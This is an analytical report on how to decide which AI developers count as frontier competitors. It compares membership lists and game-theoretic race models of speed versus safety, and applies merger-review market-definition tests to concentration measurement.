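# Deciding which AI developers count as frontier competitors in race and concentration analysis

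## The candidates and the terms used to describe them

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone who models their competition as a race, or measures how concentrated the field is, first needs to know how many of them there are, but published counts differ. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of laboratories racing under a shared risk of catastrophe, assumes three. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, counts seven. A wider group of sixteen companies made the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul AI summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

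These counts directly affect measured concentration. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. With firms of equal size, the index is 3,333 for three firms, 1,429 for seven and 625 for sixteen. Real shares are unequal, and a firm with 1 percent of the market adds only one point, so in practice a dispute over very small developers moves the index less than these figures suggest.

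The labs in Gan's baseline race model share one set of parameters, so a fourth lab enters as a full rival, not a marginal one. Gan finds that more labs make each lab race harder, provided the number of labs does not change the industry's total hazard at a given research effort. The baseline's three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses the number as an illustrative input. The same paper then applies the model to a White House agreement that six companies signed. These choices are fine for modelling, but neither number shows how many labs are actually racing.

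### Foundation models and frontier developers

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The same model may write software for one customer and summarise contracts for another. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models at or near the best current level.

The word "trains" matters here because Sexton separates models from what the industry calls harnesses, the software that connects a model to a computer and lets it act there. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw are harnesses. A company could run a very popular harness on somebody else's model and never train one. It would then be a customer of the frontier developers and, at most, a competitor of theirs further down the supply chain.

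"Near" is harder to define. Sexton defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time, but the list that follows is fairly generous. It includes Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic models that were only weeks old when the memo came out in May 2026. Sexton calls training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a workable proxy for the frontier, and laws in Europe, California and New York set thresholds by it. The memo does not apply this proxy to the seven candidates it lists.

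The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large American developers fund, has a more exact rule. For membership purposes, its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". In December 2026, for example, a general-purpose model would qualify if it outperformed every model that was already in wide use in December 2025. The comparison may rest on ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of dangerous capabilities, but the Forum does not say what happens when the two disagree, or when a model wins on some benchmarks and loses on others.

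The threshold is therefore about a year behind the leader. When the field moves quickly, a developer can be a long way behind and still meet it. Under this wording, last year's best model also still qualifies, because it outperforms all the other models of its age. The Forum acknowledges that it chose a definition broader than the state of the art to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work, which is a sensible aim for a membership body. An analyst counting rivals for first place would probably want a tighter rule.

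### Twelve candidates

From here on, this report applies each test of membership to twelve candidates: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The list is deliberately wide because the tests can remove developers from it but not add any.

The description of each developer includes how it releases its models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them (open weights), so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Others keep them private and sell access to the model, which runs on their own or a partner's machines.

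OpenAI's newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, from November 2026. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The same article lists Claude Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's current model and Gemini 4 Carbon as Google's. Within ten days, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues were reviewing another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

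All three companies keep these models closed. Anthropic has only ever offered closed models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), an article about an open letter supporting open weights. OpenAI and Google signed that letter in July and have released smaller open models, gpt-oss and Gemma respectively, but their flagships stayed closed. Signing the letter is therefore a poor guide to what a company does with its best model.

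xAI, which is part of the rocket company SpaceX, makes the Grok models. Grok 4.3 is the version on Sexton's list from May. Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 and had reached version 1.3 by early September, when that version appeared in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Meta's earlier Llama models had open weights, and Meta too signed the July letter.

Microsoft and Amazon belong on a candidate list because reasonable analysts would disagree about them. Both are far better known for renting out computing power and selling access to other developers' models than for their own models, and Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor. But both also train models. Microsoft introduced MAI-1-preview, a large model trained in-house, in August 2025, and Amazon has sold its Nova models since December 2024. The US government has dealt with Microsoft as a developer in its own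 right. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to hand over early versions of their models for evaluation before release. Sexton's seven include neither Microsoft nor Amazon.

Mistral, in Paris, is the only European candidate. It released Mistral Large 3 with open weights.

The four Chinese developers have mostly favoured open weights. When Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index of models on 27 October, it named DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 among the models whose weights had already been released. It also classed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights, which would matter to someone counting open-weight developers that day. Alibaba has published the weights of many, but not all, of its Qwen models.

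All twelve companies on the list train their own large models, so a rule based only on that would exclude none of them. Model names go out of date much faster than company names. At least five of the seven developers in Sexton's May memo had released a newer model by the end of November, but the companies were still the obvious ones to discuss. These facts concern models that the public can use or has at least heard of, and some developers keep stronger ones for internal use.

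### Lists made by signature or membership

It would save a good deal of trouble to borrow a list that already exists. Three are current, public and easy to cite.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a one-page voluntary pact on safety controls and audits, which President Trump called "morally binding". Its signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). All but Nvidia are on the candidate list. Nvidia also releases models, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* includes one from its Nemotron 3 series, but it is important to the race because it sells the chips on which most of the others train. Counting it as a sixth competitor would mix two levels of the supply chain. There is also some doubt about what to call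 one of the other five, since Basu lists xAI, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes Elon Musk as attending the meeting as the head of SpaceX.

Six weeks later, on 9 November, governments and companies jointly signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Only four are on the candidate list. Black Forest Labs is known for image generation and Synthesia for video, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models made by others. Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon are not listed.

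The Call sets out duties for "developers of frontier models", including providing a way to shut a model down, but it does not define a frontier model or identify which signers develop one. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, seems to have noticed this problem. The report's opening summary singles out OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, the same four candidates considered here.

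The list also differs between versions. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which went online a day after the Canadian page, lists nine companies, without Sakana AI, and nine governments, compared with six on the Canadian page. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, which accounts for the added governments but not for Sakana AI's absence. Any count based on the Call should therefore specify the version used.

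The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a real test, because applicants have to qualify. Its *Membership* page names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop *or deploy* frontier models at scale, so a cloud company that only deploys other people's models could in principle meet this requirement. It must also have published guidelines for evaluating risks, have a review process that could delay a release, support outside research on safety, and take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years. A developer with the best model in the world would fail if it declined to publish its guidelines or to pay. Since firms have to apply, xAI's absence is not evidence about the quality of Grok.

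| Developer | White House Accord | Paris Call | Frontier Model Forum | Sexton's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | no | yes | yes |
| xAI | yes | no | no | yes |
| Microsoft | no | yes | yes | no |
| Amazon | no | no | yes | no |
| Mistral | no | yes | no | yes |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | yes |
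| Alibaba | no | no | no | no |
| Moonshot | no | no | no | no |
| Zhipu | no | no | no | no |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on all three of the lists that companies join. The Accord and the Forum each have six names but share only four. No Chinese developer is on any of the three lists. An analyst who used one of them as the set of competitors would rule out Chinese competition before doing any analysis, only because Chinese firms had not joined an American pact, a declaration launched in Paris or a trade body with American members.

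Shorter lists have the same problem. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies have been planning their own standards body. Their plan shows that they are willing to cooperate on standards, but it doesn't support the figure of three in Gan's model, because a fourth developer could still be close enough to matter.

These lists are the right tool for some questions. A study of whom the Accord commits should use its signers, including Nvidia, and one of how the industry shares safety information could reasonably start from the Forum's members. For a race model or a concentration figure, the set of competitors has to come from evidence about the developers themselves. This report first examines how the number of competitors affects a race model, which shows how much an error in the count can matter. It then tests the twelve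 candidates on market substitution, training compute and measured capability. Finally, it considers how to treat linked firms, calculates concentration, and checks how much the result depends on which developers are included.

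## What the number of competitors does in a race model

Which developers to count depends on the purpose of the analysis. A race model is a formal model in which several developers trade speed against safety while competing to finish first. It should include every developer that could win and any other whose progress changes what the leader does. If OpenAI would release a model sooner because DeepSeek was catching up, DeepSeek belongs in the race model even if it has no real chance of winning.

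A concentration study is about power over a market or over governments, so the developers that matter may differ from those in a race model. Microsoft's own models may not put it near the front of a race, but customers and ministers still have to deal with it because of its cloud business.

A pacing agreement, in which developers slow down together, can depend on developers that its rules cannot reach. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes rules that would bind only American companies. The group argues that these rules would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. But the proposals would let the US relax its risk limit if China accelerated, so the four Chinese candidates matter to such an agreement even though it would not bind them.

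Of these three uses, only race modelling puts a simple count of competitors, usually written n or N, into its equations. Models differ considerably in what effect this count has and which kind of developer it includes.

### A race among n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple game that much of the later literature cites. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

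A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at an enmity of 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, a team that drops every precaution gains only a small advantage.

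Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. This would raise its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would also add ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

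More teams raise the risk in this model because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more competitors.

The number of teams and the enmity between them, meaning how much they mind losing to one another, appear only as a product, so doubling one does as much harm as doubling the other. An analyst with only a rough estimate of enmity therefore gains little by determining whether there are five labs or six. Bova and colleagues study a pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which lowers enmity. If the firms valued those causes as highly as their own success, pledging half the prize would halve the effective enmity. In the no-information game, that would cancel a doubling of the number of teams.

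When every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing s − Δ, which is then the probability that its AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader can choose that level without being overtaken. With more teams, the best two are closer together on average, so the leader chooses less safety. For n teams, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is above e, the formula has a correction for leaders far enough ahead to choose complete safety.

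In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore skip safety precautions that strong teams mostly take. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What teams know | μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams |
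|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Own capability | 1 | 56% | 63% | 68% | 72% |
| All capabilities | 1 | 42% | 53% | 61% | 67% |
| Nothing | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All capabilities | 5 | 9.7% | 14.0% | 18.1% | 21.9% |

An extra team can leave the risk unchanged or reduce it. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and skill matters enough, every team is completely safe until n exceeds μ/e, which is ten teams in the fourth row. If teams know only their own capability, adding some can reduce the risk, because a disaster then requires a weak winner, and all the teams are less likely to be weak when there are more of them. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two teams with five. At this enmity, five are safer once μ passes about 3.8. With μ at 5, however, the risk stops falling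 at about four teams and is back up to 10 percent by nine.

In this game, n is the number of teams that have the same chance of winning before anyone's capability is known. They may turn out very unequal, but nobody can say in advance which will be weak. A developer that everybody knows is two years behind doesn't fit that description, and counting it in n would overstate the pressure on the others.

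### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes a budget, which Armstrong's model does not. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, which its firms divide between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays arrival.

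When the pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe if any firm reaches AGI. This happens because of a collective-action problem. A firm that spends on speed takes some of the chance of winning from its rivals, but a firm that spends on safety shares the benefit with them, because a catastrophe caused by one firm hurts them all.

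The model also has a critical market size, above which firms expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI but race anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stayed out would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on the same cutoff. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. An analyst who counted six firms when the true number was on the other side of the cutoff could therefore be wrong about whether to expand or restrict computing power, not just by how much.

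The effect of an extra competitor also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, partly because private firms respond by slowing down. Such a project could make the race safer even though it adds a competitor.

### Gan's racing hurdle

In both models, more labs mean more racing, but the models describe different events. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power and technology instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Adding a lab is therefore closer to the entry of a well-funded newcomer than to the break-up of an existing company. The fixed-pool model better describes a merger between two labs.

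In Gan's model, the race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the dangerous capabilities arrive. Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in accumulated hazard from one more month of delay. A lab accepts the delay only if that value reaches a threshold, its racing hurdle, so labs with higher hurdles go faster.

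The hurdle comes from weighing a small increase in one lab's research:

1. The cost is added hazard. Gan gives each of the N labs one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a speed-up by one lab adds only one Nth of what the same speed-up by all of them would add.
2. The gain has two parts. Each month saved brings the lab's payoff closer, which is worth the monthly discount rate r. It also improves the lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N.
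3. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the hurdle, Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The κ in this formula is the contest sensitivity, which measures how strongly a head start raises a developer's chance of winning. In Gan's model, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. At κ = 0 a lead makes no difference and the winner is random, while at very high values the first to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

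The other symbol, π, is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. It equals Π/(Π + NB), where Π is the prize and B is what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. An extra lab adds another B to the total, so π falls. But it also gives each lab one more rival to take the prize from, and N − 1 rises faster than π falls. The table shows this with Gan's values, where the prize is three times B.

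| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize share, π | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| (N − 1)π | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Nr (% a month) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| κ(N − 1)π (% a month) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Racing hurdle (% a month) | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Computing power for capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of the race (months) | 27.7 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

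Almost all of the increase comes from the contest between labs. If a single rule set the same research share for every lab, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent a month, and the race would last 69 months with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

The third lab adds 22 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe and the fourth adds six. A fifth adds nothing, since the labs have already put all the computing power they can into research. The same limit would apply to Sexton's seven, so counting seven labs instead of four makes almost no difference in this calibration. Adding the third lab has about as large an effect as halving the contest sensitivity, κ, from its baseline, which gives a 49 percent probability of catastrophe with three labs.

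None of these figures is a forecast. The AI Futures Project's example uses three companies only to convert a total risk of about 40 percent into an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month, and it gives its numbers "for the sake of example". Gan also took the 18-month race and the 75 percent risk at full speed from that example. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of only 5 to 10 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes the three labs choose the research share that the calibration assumes.

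Gan did not measure κ but chose the value at which three labs spend half their computing power on research. The table holds that value fixed as the number of labs changes, so it shows the effect of a lab entering or leaving, not of an analyst miscounting. An analyst who believed there were four labs and fitted the model to the same observed speed would get a κ of about 0.056. The probability of catastrophe would still be 75 percent, but the miscount would change the explanation of the race and the predicted effects of policy. A year's lead would multiply the odds by about 2 instead of 2.5. Gan reports one such refit, with five labs, in which removing the contest closes 83 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent for three.

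### Whether each lab brings its own hazard

The rising hurdle also depends on the assumption that each lab carries one Nth of the industry's hazard. Gan assumes this to isolate the strategic effect of the number of labs, not to estimate how risk behaves. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, a fourth lab no longer reduces the danger that each lab takes into account.

When the hazard per lab is fixed, the hurdle is about 7.5 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Individual labs race hardest when there are three of them, and their research shares can fall as more join. Total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, in all of Gan's calibrated cases, because each new lab is another place where something can go wrong. Gan warns that this is a numerical result and need not hold in general.

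*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) goes further and finds that two competitors are the worst case. This disagrees with the fixed-pool model, which Polborn later co-wrote. In the 2025 paper, each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in the contest, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone. A loser can therefore cause the catastrophe too, whereas in Armstrong's game only the winner's safety mattered.

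If all players start equal, loosening the restraints slightly raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to α(N − 1)/N², where α is Polborn's version of contest sensitivity. The value of (N − 1)/N² is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.08 for twelve, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. The player at the edge of the threshold faces the full added risk of catastrophe however many rivals there are, so adding rivals reduces the incentive to loosen the restraints but leaves most of the deterrent in place.

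The result depends on a condition that the paper mentions in its text but not in its abstract. With more players, each also has less to lose, because each has a smaller chance of the prize. Let v be the value of the prize to the keenest player, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. The pressure towards recklessness is proportional to (N − 1)v/(N(N + v)). Two players are the worst case only if v is below 1, that is, if the keenest player values victory less than it fears catastrophe. At v = 1, two and three players are equally bad, and at v = 3, three players are the worst case.

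Gan's hurdle also peaks at three when hazard is fixed per lab, because the two expressions are the same function of N. Gan's and Polborn's headline results therefore differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about hazard. A bigger field makes every lab more reckless if one lab's extra speed adds only one Nth of the danger, but eventually makes each lab more careful if it adds the full amount. Neither paper has data on which assumption is true of AI, so an analyst who reports how risk varies with the number of developers should state which one produced the result.

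In Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor also matters much more than the rest. In any equilibrium without randomisation, all players choose the same level of restraint, because anyone more careful than the least careful rival gives up strength without making the world safer. Which levels can last depends only on the most reckless player's preferences. Leaving that player out of the set can therefore change which levels of restraint the model predicts, whereas leaving out a more cautious developer only reduces N by one.

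This makes it hard to add players "with everything else equal". A new player may be more reckless than all the existing ones. *To regulate or not* (2019), an evolutionary model of the AI race, includes teams that always develop unsafely. A larger group is more likely to include at least one such team, which then wins, so regulation is needed under a wider range of conditions. If one developer in ten were of this type, a field of two would include at least one 19 percent of the time, and a field of twelve 72 percent. Polborn's reassuring result assumes that the keenest player's preferences stay fixed as the field grows, which is not guaranteed when real developers enter.

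### Races between two

Some of the most detailed recent models do not vary the number of competitors. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, and while the more capable firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main analysis, racing is the only equilibrium if the danger is low. If the danger is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. In between, either can happen. Two evenly matched firms with identical technology may race or wait depending on what each expects of the other, so even a perfectly accurate count of competitors would not determine how fast they go. The firms can restrain each other because they can see a rival speed up and respond, though a delay before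 new capabilities become visible makes restraint harder to sustain. Labs in Gan's model cannot do this because they choose one research share for the whole race.

One firm can be ahead of the other. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and the leader may advance a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pause until either safety or the rival catches up. The follower affects the leader's timing without ever leading, which is the reason to include close followers in a race model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The players would then be countries, and eleven of the twelve candidates, all except Mistral, would belong to one of the two.

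*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release technologies that may be unsafe. Each can deploy now, or test privately and decide later. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the market, which can push both to release too early. But deployment also reveals whether the technology is safe, so if the two technologies are similar and private testing is not very informative, a firm may prefer to let its rival deploy first.

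A second competitor can delay release as well as hasten it. For a given first-mover advantage, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, competing firms go from releasing too early to releasing early too seldom. At still higher risk, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. Choi and colleagues measure "too early" and "too seldom" against what would maximise the two firms' joint profit, not against what is best for society. A firm counts as a competitor in this model if it has a product that could take customers by coming first, so a firm whose AI model is well short of the frontier might qualify.

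The evidence from human behaviour also comes from two-player races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every round. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

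The preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most robust pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest models, the odds were then roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, with the other variables at their baseline.

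The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and "watching a rival take risks" would describe the data better. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play.

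The experiment supports counting a developer as a frontier competitor if others react to it. It cannot show the effect of adding a third or fourth rival, because every race had two players. The setback also affected only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, which is central to most of the models above.

### Who can count as one of the N

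To apply Gan's formula to real developers, an analyst has to convert a set of unequal competitors into an effective N, and the result depends heavily on contest sensitivity (κ). At Gan's baseline, a lab that would finish a year behind two level leaders still wins the prize 17 percent of the time, about half an equal share. If κ were twice as high, it would win 8 percent of the time. The same evidence about a developer's models could therefore make it a serious rival or a marginal one, depending on κ. The analyst also needs the gap at the finish, which today's benchmark results can only suggest.

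How far behind a developer can be and still compete depends on what racing costs. Fudenberg and Koh assume no direct cost of development, and in their model developers that are behind always race. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that teams must pay for research whether or not they win, and that the winner takes everything. Only the most competitive teams then take part, so the model determines the number of racers, which they expect to stay small because the goal is so hard. Frontier training is expensive enough that Naudé and Dimitri's cost assumption seems better for a company spending its own money, though a developer backed by a government or a very rich parent company may stay in a race it expects to lose.

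The models also treat competitors as independent. In Gan's model, each lab advances on its own computing power and keeps its findings private. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there were. Real open releases don't have that full effect, because they come late and leave some research private. But a developer that builds mainly on others' published work still fits poorly in a model that gives each lab a separate frontier.

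Ownership also makes competitors less independent. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so it would share in the prize if Anthropic won. In Armstrong's terms, Amazon's enmity towards Anthropic is lower than its enmity towards OpenAI, so modelling Amazon and Anthropic as ordinary rivals would overstate the competition between them.

For a pacing agreement, these models can show what happens when a developer stays outside, which is a more direct test than the size of N. Gan models the extreme case, where one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace and the other two choose their own. Those two cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is 27 percent of the reduction from binding all three. An analyst could leave each candidate in turn out of an agreement that binds the rest, and keep in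 the set every developer whose absence brings back much of the risk.

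## Testing whether developers are substitutes: market definition from merger review

When competition authorities review a merger, they must decide which firms compete with each other. They usually begin by defining a relevant market, meaning the products and the geographic area within which firms constrain one another. The firms that sell in that market count as competitors, and authorities calculate concentration from their market shares.

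An analyst measuring concentration in AI can use the same method. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) took a similar approach to mapping the AI supply chain, focusing on products that consumers see as rough substitutes. It put the frontier at models with capabilities between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An analyst can check such a grouping as merger reviewers do, by working out how customers would respond if everything in the group became slightly worse value for money.

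### The hypothetical monopolist test

Suppose one company owned every product in a group. If it raised prices a little and so many customers left that it lost money, those customers must have had good alternatives outside the group, and the group is too narrow to be a market. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a narrow group, such as one developer's flagship models.
2. Suppose that a single profit-maximising firm is the only seller of that group, now and in future, and that it makes a small but lasting price rise on at least one product. Prices outside the group stay the same.
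3. Estimate how many sales would leave the group altogether. A customer who moves to another product inside the group still pays the monopolist.
4. If the rise would be profitable, the group is a relevant market. If not, add the closest remaining substitute and repeat.

American authorities often use a price increase of 5 percent, according to *Market Definition*, a section of the US Department of Justice's 2023 Merger Guidelines. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) gives a normal range of 5 to 10 percent. Lawyers call such an increase a SSNIP, a small but significant and non-transitory increase in price. The 2023 American version of the test also covers other worse terms, such as lower quality or less effort to innovate.

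The test shows whether a group is too narrow, but it doesn't pick out a single correct market. The Department of Justice gives the example of a merger that created a worldwide monopoly in food, which would harm competition in the markets for food, baked goods, cookies, low-fat cookies and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies. All of these are valid markets. Similarly, access to AI models, access to frontier models and access to frontier models for programming could all be markets at once, with different developers in each, so the test doesn't give a single number of competitors.

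Authorities seldom carry out the full calculation. The European Commission in most cases uses the test only as a framework for interpreting other evidence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) moved in the same direction when it revised its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* in March 2021. According to the law firm Freshfields, the revision removed some of the detailed guidance on the test and made market definition more qualitative.

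The American guidelines now list the test as one of four methods. The others are direct evidence that the merging firms compete, direct evidence of market power, and practical signs of a separate market, such as distinct customers or prices. In *Market Mayhem*, a history of the guidelines, Jacobson regrets the change and credits the test with keeping the method consistent from 1982 until 2023. An outside analyst of AI lacks the internal documents and sales records that authorities can demand, and so will also mostly use the test as a framework.

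### Critical loss

The arithmetic behind step 4 is short. Let M be the margin, the share of the price left after paying the cost of serving one more unit. If the price is 1 and the firm sells one unit, its profit is M. After a price rise of X and a loss of a fraction L of sales, its profit is (M + X)(1 − L). The two are equal when

L = X / (X + M).

This is the critical loss, the share of sales that, if lost, would make the price rise unprofitable. The analyst compares it with the predicted loss, an estimate of the share that would actually be lost. The margins in the table are hypothetical.

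| Margin | Critical loss, 5% price rise | Critical loss, 10% price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

The test could start with the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, assuming a 50 percent margin. A 5 percent rise would take the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra from $8 to $8.40 per million tokens. At that margin, the rise is unprofitable if the group loses more than 9.1 percent of its sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would lose 12 percent, mostly to open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The group is then too narrow, and the three Chinese developers are added. If the same price rise across all six would lose only 4 percent of sales, the six form a market.

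Suppose the three American companies would have lost 8 percent of their sales. Their flagships would be a market on their own if the margin were 50 percent but not if it were 70 percent, because at 70 percent any loss above 6.7 percent makes the price increase unprofitable. The number of competitors could therefore be three or six, depending on a margin that outsiders can only guess.

Critical loss falls as margins rise, but the predicted loss is normally smaller too. A high margin normally means that a firm's customers are not very sensitive to price, or the firm would have cut its price to win more of them. The Department of Justice warns against concluding from the lower critical loss that high-margin industries have broad markets.

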